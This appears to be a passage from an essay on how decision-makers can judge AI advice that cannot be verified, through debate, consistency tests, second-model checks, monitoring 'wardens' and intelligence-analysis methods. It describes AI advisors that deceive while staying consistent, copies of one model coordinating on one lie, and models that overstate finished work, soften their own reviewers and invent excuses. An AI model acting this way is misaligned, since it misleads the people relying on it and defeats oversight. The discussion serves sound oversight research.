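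Strategic choices are especially vulnerable to this problem because they shape later ones. A minister might correctly decide to join the alliance but leave the debate convinced that the neighbouring country's government is irrational. That belief could determine how she responds to its next offer to negotiate.

### A recommendation under debate

The alliance makes a good test case. Suppose one AI system argues for joining this year, another argues for staying out, and both can quote documents. The table lists some claims they might dispute.

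| Disputed claim | What would settle it | Can she check it before signing? |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty obliges members to send troops | The text of the treaty | Yes |
| Membership would cost 0.6% of national income a year | Budgets and the members' current contributions | Mostly |
| The neighbour has moved six brigades to the border since spring | Satellite images | Yes, if her intelligence services have them |
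| Members kept such promises in three of four past cases | Historical records | Yes, once the debaters agree which cases count |
| The members would fight for this country | A war | No |
| Joining would deter the neighbour, not provoke it | What the neighbour does, and what it would have done otherwise | No |
| The protection is worth some loss of independence | Nothing that everyone would accept | No, it depends on values |

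Debate works well on the first four. If the treaty obliges each member only to take whatever action it thinks necessary, the second debater will quote that clause, and the minister can read it for herself. She might never have found it alone in a 200-page file. The first debater also has a reason to describe the treaty accurately from the start, because its rival will read the same file.

The debate over the fifth claim goes differently from the one over the budget. The first debater breaks the question of whether the members would fight into smaller ones about their past record, the troops they have promised to station in the country, and a poll in which 62% of voters in the largest member state favoured defending it. The second debater accepts all three facts but disputes what follows from the poll, since people who answer a pollster in peacetime aren't being asked to send their own children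 to war. The first debater replies with polls taken before two earlier wars. The second accepts those too, but argues that those wars were different. Each round gives her another fact she can check, but doesn't settle how much that fact matters.

Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in judging how much one experiment shows about whether a model is scheming. They still think breaking up a hard question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true of the research they discuss. It is plausibly true for the minister, because how much she can learn from a peacetime poll is a more manageable question than whether to join, and historians and pollsters can help her with it.

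She would then have to combine the parts, which in the budget meant adding them up. Suppose joining is the right choice only if four things are true: the members would fight, the neighbour would be deterred, the alliance will survive the next election in its largest member state, and no better arrangement is available. After hearing the debates, she thinks each is 80% likely. If the four are independent, the chance that all are true is about 41%, and she should probably stay out. But the chance could be as high as 80% if they tend to fail together, because a hostile government in the largest state would make the first three false at once, or as low as 20% if they tend to fail separately.

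Her four verdicts are the same in each case. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain parts that depend on one another. The debaters can argue about that election and what else would fail with it, but she won't find a document that shows which of them is right.

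## Consistency tests, questioning and second models

The minister weighing the alliance can check whether her AI advisor's estimates are consistent with each other, even though she can't check whether they are right. Suppose the advisor tells her in separate conversations that each of the four conditions for joining is 80% likely to hold, and then that there is an 85% chance that all four hold. She can see that the advisor has made a mistake without knowing anything about alliances, because all four conditions can't be more likely to hold than any one of them is.

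The test doesn't tell her whether to join. An answer of 25% passes, and so does 75%, although she should probably stay out if the chance is 25% and join if it is 75%.

### Answers that can't all be right

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned tests like this into a general method. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For example, if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must have at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The tester asks an AI system each question separately and checks whether its answers fit that relation. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

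The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Suppose the advisor gives a 50% chance that the neighbour will attack within ten years and, in another conversation, a 70% chance that it won't. These add up to 120%, so at least one of the two answers must be off by 10 points or more, whatever the real probability is.

An advisor that bet on these forecasts would be certain to lose money. It should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the neighbour attacks, and 70 cents for one that pays \$1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the advisor spends \$1.20 to win \$1 whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this idea to measure how bad a violation is. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the profit that a trader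 could guarantee against it in a simulated betting market is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The score is zero when the two forecasts add up to 100%, and about 0.043 for forecasts of 50% and 70%. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which forecasts of 50% and 60% just reach. The same gap produces a higher score near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their score is more than five times that of 50% and 60%.

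Consistency tests can expose errors in systems that are far better than any human. No player can say whether Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, has judged a difficult position correctly. But when a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so Leela's assessment should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 400,000 positions, using Leela's scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In about 200 of them, the assessment changed by more than 0.25 after the forced move. In a similar test that rotated and mirrored the board, a program that searched deliberately for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

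The method also works on some questions about values. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about how strict bail should be can agree that this is wrong. The minister could test advice on detention in the same way. An advisor that approves a power that leads to 450 days of innocent detention for each life saved shouldn't reject an otherwise identical one that leads to 300.

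### What a pass is worth

Passing consistency tests is some evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules, and compared their consistency with their accuracy once the outcomes were known. The most informative rule was that the chance of $A$ and $B$ together equals the chance of $A$ times the chance of $B$ given $A$. Forecasters that broke it less had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 was much less informative. Its correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the forecasters that obeyed it best tended to be slightly less accurate.

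The researchers tested few forecasters, and they note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link. They also built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit each other better. Its answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. So consistency is much weaker evidence of skill when a developer has trained the model to be consistent.

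A forecaster that answers 50% to every question obeys several of the rules. A dishonest advisor that wanted the country to join the alliance could do more harm by putting the chance of an attack at 60% when its own best estimate was 10%. It would still pass every consistency test if it adjusted its other forecasts to match, giving a 40% chance of no attack, a higher chance that the neighbour will call up reservists, and a lower chance of a trade agreement.

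Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Anyone can use them now to find out which forecasters contradict themselves, though not which are right until then.

### Asking the same advisor again

Police interview suspects separately because people who are lying find it hard to invent the same details. The minister can do something similar with a single AI advisor, as long as each conversation starts without memory of the others.

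She can begin by changing the wording. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 forecasting questions in several wordings each, its answers differed by more than 20 points for about one question in eight. Randomness explained less than a fifth of these large differences. They also tested an older model that judged whether court cases involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact the model relied on most in each case, without changing its meaning, half of its "no violation" decisions became "violation". Rewording can therefore expose brittle judgement, but if the answer stays the same, she knows only that it doesn't depend on the phrases she tried.

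The minister can also pretend to want a different answer. In the South Korean dispute over Cabinet meetings, each side had asked Gemini a question that suited its own case. Either side could have asked again while posing as the other. When seeking advice on the alliance, the minister could say in one conversation that she hopes to join and in another that she hopes to stay out. If the advisor's estimate of the chance of war changes, it has adjusted the facts to please her, as the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment adjusted their positions to suit a judge. Its recommendation may reasonably change, since people with different aims should sometimes do different things.

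This test can detect flattery but not an advisor with a fixed aim of its own, because that advisor would try to persuade every minister to join, whatever she said she wanted.

Her third option is to ask for details that somebody can check elsewhere. Suppose the advisor makes twenty claims to show that alliance members keep their promises, and four are false. If her officials check five at random, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one false claim. The error may be an honest mistake, but they would know not to rely on the rest. If the advisor has instead chosen twenty true claims and left out the broken promises, the officials could check all twenty and find nothing wrong.

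Sometimes a direct question is enough to reveal that an AI has oversold its work. The models in Ryan Greenblatt's tests usually admitted that they hadn't finished a task when he asked them. But if they oversold their work out of habit, as he suspects, their answers are weak evidence of how an advisor that was deliberately misleading its user would respond.

A capable advisor has several ways to stay consistent. Human accomplices have to agree on their story in advance and remember it, but copies of one model don't need to, because if the model reasons the same way each time, it will tell the same lie in every conversation. An advisor can also anticipate related questions and make its answers agree. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together, the rate of large errors on pairs of opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, although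 the rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That was a simple instruction to a 2023 model, and a much stronger model could work out for itself which related questions a checker was likely to ask.

An advisor can also lie only about a judgement with few checkable consequences, such as whether the other members would really fight. Fluri and colleagues mention research on questioning a model over several turns. Because that research used questions with known answers, it can show how often questioning exposes a mistake, but not how often a lie about the next twenty years would survive.

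Some contradictions aren't errors. Suppose the advisor gives a 10% chance of invasion when it expects the minister to move troops to the border, and a 40% chance when it doesn't. Both estimates may be right, because the forecast affects what she does, which affects the outcome. Fluri and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet handle such predictions. The minister can avoid much of the problem by asking separately how likely an invasion is if she moves the troops and if she doesn't.

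### Two models that agree

Someone who distrusts one AI system can consult another. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 36% said they check AI output with a different AI tool and only 29% said they verify it most of the time. More than half (56%) had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The article doesn't give the sample size or whether those who used a second tool made fewer mistakes.

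The value of a second model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both are right 64% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions, and about 6% of those agreed answers (4 out of 68) are wrong.

If the errors have a correlation of $r$, the chance that both models are wrong is

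$$0.2^2 + r \times 0.2 \times 0.8.$$

With $r = 0.6$, the chance that both models are wrong is 13.6%, and the chance that both are right is 73.6%. An agreed answer is then wrong about 16% of the time, not much better than the 20% she would get by asking one model.

| Correlation of errors | How often the models agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other reveals |
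|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 11% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 19% | 8% |

If two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models whose errors are more correlated agree more often but are less useful as checks on each other. A minister who sees them agree 97% of the time may feel reassured even though the second model adds almost no information. She could estimate the correlation from questions with known answers, but she would have to assume that it is the same for the question about the alliance.

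### How similar the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These figures measure which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they are wrong together, so they aren't the kind of correlation shown in the table. The same researchers ran a more comparable experiment, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. A model's error was the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings,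 because if a person underrated a résumé, every model that rated it fairly would appear to make the same mistake.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. A government that buys advice from two companies may therefore not get two independent opinions.

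Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity adjusts for how often accurate models agree because both are right. When AI judges marked other models' answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right less often than the Llama model (41% against 51%).

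Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Sometimes all 37 gave the same wrong answer, so a user comparing them would have seen no disagreement.

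Most of these results come from exam questions, and many of the models are now old. Models could make the same mistakes more or less often on strategic questions. They might differ more when there is no standard answer, but they have also learned about alliances from many of the same books and articles, and nobody can measure how often they are wrong together about the next twenty years.

### Choosing a checker

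A second model can still be useful if it is different enough from the first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge each other's solutions on nine sets of questions. They measured how much accuracy improves if one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead resembled the first model and accepted 70% of its wrong answers, it would accept 28 wrong answers along with the 54 right ones, and the gain would fall to about 6 points.

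Lu and colleagues found that models generally gained most from being checked by a model from a different family, less from one in the same family, and least from checking their own work. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembled what they would have written. The strongest model families gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already checked their work while solving the problem.

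Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles such as sudoku, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Advice on an alliance is probably more like the factual questions, since a model that is wrong about the neighbour won't catch another model's mistakes about it.

### Reviewers who believe what they read

In the research by Kim and colleagues, each model answered independently. A reviewer usually reads the first model's answer, which gives the first model a chance to influence it. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt says that a separate AI reviewer gives a reasonable picture of fairly simple work, especially if he tells it not to trust existing descriptions. He describes four recurring faults:

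- When a model starts its own reviewers, it sometimes gives them instructions that lead to gentler reviews.
- A model's write-up sometimes convinces reviewers that it has achieved something when it hasn't. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- Reviewers' ratings can be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that cheat and exaggerate look better.
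- Reviewers miss cheating much more often if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to look for.

He also found that models made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, for example by calling it a topic for the future or citing time limits that didn't exist. AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. The models were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something was missing.

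These are one researcher's impressions, and he didn't count how often each fault occurred, but they suggest some easy precautions. The minister's officials should choose the second model and write its instructions themselves. They should also ask it about the alliance before showing it the first model's advice, because its opinion is no longer independent if it starts from a persuasive case.

The last of Greenblatt's faults is the hardest to avoid, because officials can only tell a reviewer to look for kinds of cheating they have already thought of.

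### A model that watches for manipulation

A second model can also watch the conversation and warn the user if the advisor seems to be manipulating her. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 people in *LLM Wardens*. Each person used an AI system to help make four decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the system had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a worse fund with a high fee.

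Without help, participants did what the system was steering them to do 65.4% of the time. The figure was 30.4% for participants who had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything. The effect was large for the investment, a choice of business strategy and a request to access files, but it wasn't statistically significant for hiring. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because people will often have to rely on weaker models to watch stronger ones.

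The warden also made people wary of good advice. When the AI system was honest, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment task, the warden sometimes described honest advice to seek the best average return as possible manipulation.

This cost matters if most advisors are honest. Let $q$ be the chance that an advisor is manipulative. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, a warden improves decisions on average only when

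$$35q > 8.6(1-q),$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 20%. A minister who thought there was a 10% chance of manipulation would make slightly worse decisions with a warden than without one. If following a manipulative advisor were five times as costly as rejecting an honest one, the threshold would fall to about 5%. (Some of the lost cooperation did little harm, since participants who refused an honest request for folder access often offered the specific files instead.)

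In the experiment, participants had information that could show the advice was bad, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds and fees, so the warden could help by sending them back to it. A minister deciding on an alliance has no table of odds to check. A warden might notice that the advisor is pressing her to decide quickly, but it couldn't identify a calm, polite estimate of the neighbour's intentions as false. The warden and the manipulator were both versions of Google's Gemini, so the results don't show how a warden would do against a manipulator trained to avoid its warnings.

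### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Economists and psychologists have looked for ways to reward honest answers when nobody knows the truth. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If a share $x$ of the group gives an answer and the average prediction was $y$, that part of the score is

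$$\ln\frac{x}{y}.$$

(Prelec uses a geometric average for the predictions, and a second part of the score rewards people for predicting accurately.)

Suppose 30% of a panel say that the alliance's members wouldn't fight, but the panel had predicted that only 20% would say so. That answer scores $\ln(0.3/0.2)$, or about 0.41. The opposite answer scores $\ln(0.7/0.8)$, or about −0.13, although most of the panel gave it. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so from each person's point of view her real opinion is the one the group is most likely to underestimate. Prelec proved that in a large enough group honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too.

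In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used the same idea to find correct answers held by a minority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicts, which marks it as the better answer.

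Prelec's method seems well suited to the Colombian law results. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no way of combining the answers can do so without an answer key, but the vote's failure doesn't prove that. Prelec's method might do better, but only if the models that are right also expect the others to be wrong.

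In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described in 2021, two groups of forecasters work separately on the same question, and each is scored on how well it predicts the other's median answer. If neither group knows what the other is thinking, its best guess is usually what a careful group would conclude from the evidence. On questions whose outcomes became known, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes.

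Both methods fail when everyone shares the same bias. Suppose two groups of AI models estimate how much joining the alliance would reduce the chance of war. Both have learned from histories that exaggerate what alliances achieve, so they answer 25 percentage points when the truth is 5. Each group predicts the other perfectly and gets the best possible score. Under Prelec's method, if every model gives the same wrong answer and expects the others to give it, $x$ and $y$ are both 100%, so every model scores zero and the scores don't reveal the error.

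Copies of one model can coordinate more easily, because each can predict the others' answers by working out its own. Copies that wanted to mislead the minister could settle on the same false answer without communicating, and would score as well as honest forecasters. A panel needs members who learned about the world in different ways. A retired ambassador who spent ten years in the neighbour's capital may add more than ten more models.

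## How intelligence analysts weigh judgements they cannot verify

Governments already employ people whose work resembles the retired ambassador's. Intelligence analysts read reports from spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and tell ministers what other governments are probably doing and planning. Ministers often have to act before anyone knows whether the analysts were right, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Intelligence services have been writing rules for this situation since the 1950s, and researchers have tested a few of them.

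Analysts distinguish between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody is hiding, such as how many missiles a country has, and a spy could steal it. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet, such as who will rule that country in ten years. The political scientist Joseph Nye used the distinction in a 1994 article, when he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates.

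Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who oversaw such estimates, had drawn a similar distinction in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In his example, an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight says that there is a new airfield in a foreign country. The photographs establish that its longest runway is 10,000 feet long. The officer adds that it is almost certainly a military airfield. Somebody knows for sure whether it is, but he can only infer it from the aircraft parked there. He also says that the country will probably lengthen the runway, which may be something "no man alive can know", because its rulers may not have decided.

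If members of the alliance the minister is considering had privately agreed to stay out of a war, that agreement would be a secret, and an AI advisor that was good at searching intercepted messages might find it. Whether the members would fight is mostly a mystery, because the people who will decide may not be in office yet. A better advisor can give her more accurate odds that they would fight, but no hidden document could confirm those odds.

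### Words that stand for odds

In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, so they had approved the wording without agreeing on what it meant. No attack came, but a single outcome couldn't show whose estimate had been best.

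Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take 12 points. Some officials pasted the chart on their walls and others laughed at it. The colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought readers would not pick up on precise wording. They had a point, since Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about most other terms.

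Vague wording has had serious consequences. In 1961 the American military chiefs thought that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The landing failed within days.

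Kent also wanted analysts who had no basis for any odds to be able to admit it by writing only that something was "possible", with no adjective. Their customers rarely accepted this. A planner who asked how many missiles China would have in six years would say that he needed the figure and would otherwise have to ask people who knew less. The analysts usually gave in, but called the result an assumption instead of an estimate. Once they had to produce tables showing how a country might divide nuclear material among weapons it hadn't yet designed. They overprinted the tables with a warning in red, in case somebody separated them from the text.

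A chatbot will usually give a planner an estimate at once, as confidently as it would state the length of a runway. Putting the warning in the same table as the estimates is a precaution worth copying, because people will paste an AI's estimates into other documents.

### The estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies finished a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, written in under three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, an American-led survey team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

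Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a secret, meaning a fact that could be discovered, rather than a mystery. United Nations inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and weren't finding any. But American leaders took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, and went to war before the inspectors had finished. A check can't correct a judgement if decision-makers would draw the same conclusion from either result.

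The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements went further than the underlying intelligence supported. Analysts had shared an assumption that Iraq had weapons, and had built new judgements on earlier ones without accounting for the uncertainty in those earlier judgements. A conclusion can be unlikely even if each judgement it needs is likely, as with the minister's four conditions for joining the alliance. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements on these weapons. It described how much they had relied on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, for the claim, which he had made up, that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and hardly any Americans had met him.

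Some analysts disagreed at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau didn't accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew most about enriching uranium, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for ordinary rockets. The classified estimate recorded these views. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they included the government's own experts on the subject.

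The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case closely, was less harsh than the official reports. He thought better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but probably wouldn't have reversed it. The available evidence made it hard to believe that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons and was risking his rule by refusing to prove it. If Jervis is right, good reasoning can produce a badly wrong answer about a secret, and people who read that reasoning would have little chance of noticing the error.

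### What American analysts must now write down

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq led to reforms, including Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and amended it in 2022. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions. They must state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is false. They must also consider other explanations, say whether their judgement has changed since the last report, and tell readers when agencies seriously disagree.

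The directive also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, as Kent had unsuccessfully proposed. "Unlikely" now means between 20% and 45%, "likely" between 55% and 80%, and "very likely" between 80% and 95%.

Analysts must keep these likelihoods separate from their confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is. Suppose the minister receives two reports that each put the chance of an attack at 60%. One rests on satellite images, intercepted orders and several independent sources, and the other on a single defector. She would gain little by delaying her decision on the first, because most of the obvious evidence is in. With the second, one more interview might move the estimate to 90% or 20%, so it may be worth waiting a week.

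The distinction between likelihood and confidence confuses people. The National Intelligence University, which is run by the American agencies themselves, found that senior readers misunderstood assessments that put both in the same sentence, which the directive forbids. It also found that people set confidence levels differently. Everyone gave most weight to source quality, but only some considered how many assumptions the judgement needed or whether the other side might be deceiving them.

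A reviewer can check whether a report follows these rules, and the agencies must run such reviews. But a report can follow all of them and still be wrong. The minister can use the rules to decide what to question in a report. If the directive had applied in 2002, a reader might have learned how much of the case for mobile laboratories depended on one man's account.

### Competing hypotheses

The best-known technique for judging rival explanations comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts to list every plausible explanation before weighing any of them, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Analysts then make a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.

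Suppose the minister's analysts want to know why the neighbour has moved six brigades to the border. It may be planning an attack, bluffing to win concessions, or holding an exercise. The analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from 2 (very well) to −2 (very badly). The percentages in brackets are the chances of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. They are invented, and Heuer's method doesn't ask for them.

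| Evidence | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six brigades have moved to the border | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) |
| Field hospitals have received blood supplies | 2 (90%) | 0 (30%) | −1 (10%) |
| Officers' families are leaving the area | 2 (90%) | 0 (30%) | −1 (10%) |
| The neighbour hasn't called up its reservists | −1 (20%) | 1 (70%) | 2 (90%) |
| Sum of the negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −2 |

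The analysts exclude the brigades, which fit every explanation equally well, from the evidence. They then add up only the negative ratings and choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, in this case a bluff.

The percentages instead favour an attack. If the three explanations were equally likely at the start and the clues are independent, multiplying the chances in each column gives a 69% chance of an attack and a 27% chance of a bluff. Heuer's method gives a different result because it leaves out how strongly the blood supplies and the departing families support an attack. It also leaves out how often neighbours attack and whether the clues are independent. If the analysts had started with a 10% chance of an attack and 45% for each of the others, a bluff would be the most likely explanation, at 58%. And if a bluffing neighbour would stage the blood supplies and the departures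 together, they should count as one clue.

Researchers have run one fairly careful test of the method with working analysts, reported in two papers. They trained a randomly chosen half of 50 British analysts to use it. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for each tribe. The correct answer, which could be calculated from the figures, was a tribe with a 46% chance.

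In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report that 9 of the 25 analysts trained in the technique chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 others who answered. Blind guessing would have produced about 6 in each group. Only 3 of the trained analysts used the information about how common each tribe was, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. Only 5 of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against an explanation.

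*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the same analysts' probabilities. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% for the trained analysts and 154% for the others. The method helped analysts recognise which facts were most useful but didn't make their answers more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across all 50 analysts, reduced the error by 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people.

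The analysts tested were mostly young, with about a year's experience and half a day's training, and they all did the same small puzzle. The puzzle gave them the four explanations, so it couldn't test whether the method helps people think of one they would otherwise miss. Such help might have mattered in 2002, when hardly anyone seriously considered that Iraq had disarmed and was hiding it. The method has still spread through several countries' intelligence services on very little evidence that it works.

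### People whose job is to disagree

A devil's advocate argues against a conclusion he may believe. A red team, in intelligence work, is a separate group that attacks the main team's conclusion or reasons as the adversary would. Both methods are appealing after a failure. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence thought Egypt wouldn't attack without better aircraft, and it called war unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked. Afterwards it set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

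There is some evidence that assigned disagreement works less well than sincere disagreement. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted other group members to think of more original ideas than someone told to play devil's advocate did. People may find it easy to discount an objection if they know it was assigned. This is a difficulty for the minister who asks one AI system to argue for the alliance and another to argue against it, although a system that quotes the treaty is useful even if its side was assigned.

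A red team can also show how uncertain a judgement is. Before American forces raided a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011, President Obama reportedly heard estimates between 40% and 95% that Osama bin Laden was living there. The lowest came from a red team that had reviewed the evidence again. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the house. Bin Laden was there, but the estimates had differed because people weighed much the same evidence differently. Obama would have known less if his officials had agreed on a single number beforehand.

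### Scoring the analysts

The best evidence on analysts' accuracy comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. A manager had the analysts attach probabilities to their forecasts in the internal versions of these reports, and outside experts later established what had happened.

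The analysts put 94% of the scored forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.24 for someone who gave every event the average probability. They erred mostly by being too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions. For example, events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time.

The researchers scored only 1,514 of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. A quarter explained past or current events, and explanations are harder to score. Another 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". A minister choosing between policies needs these most, because she wants to know the likely results of, for example, joining an alliance or staying out. Many of the remaining forecasts were too vague to score or had no numerical probability. The score was still good, at 0.09 to 0.10, when the researchers counted the vague forecasts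 as half right or assigned 50% to those without a probability.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, found the results impressive but noted that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. In Tetlock's earlier work, political experts had done much worse on forecasts that often ran for five years or more. Tetlock and Mellers also doubted that anyone knows how hard forecasting questions like these are. A forecaster who said that Chinese and Japanese forces wouldn't fight over disputed islands by a certain date may have been right only because no junior officer panicked.

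They also object that Brier scores ignore how much each mistake matters. Suppose two analysts each answer 500 questions about whether a war will break out, and one war does. The first gives every war a 2% chance and the second gives every war 10%. The first scores about 0.002 and the second about 0.012. Lower scores are better, so the first has the better record, but a government might reasonably prefer the second, who gave the war that happened five times the probability.

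*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the Canadian researchers, examined another 2,013 forecasts and found that accuracy was again very good. The reports' main judgements were as accurate as the rest, which is some evidence that easy questions don't explain the result. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), co-written by Philip Tetlock, describes a large American tournament that scored more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Some people were consistently better than others over two years, and training in probability and working in teams both predicted better forecasts.

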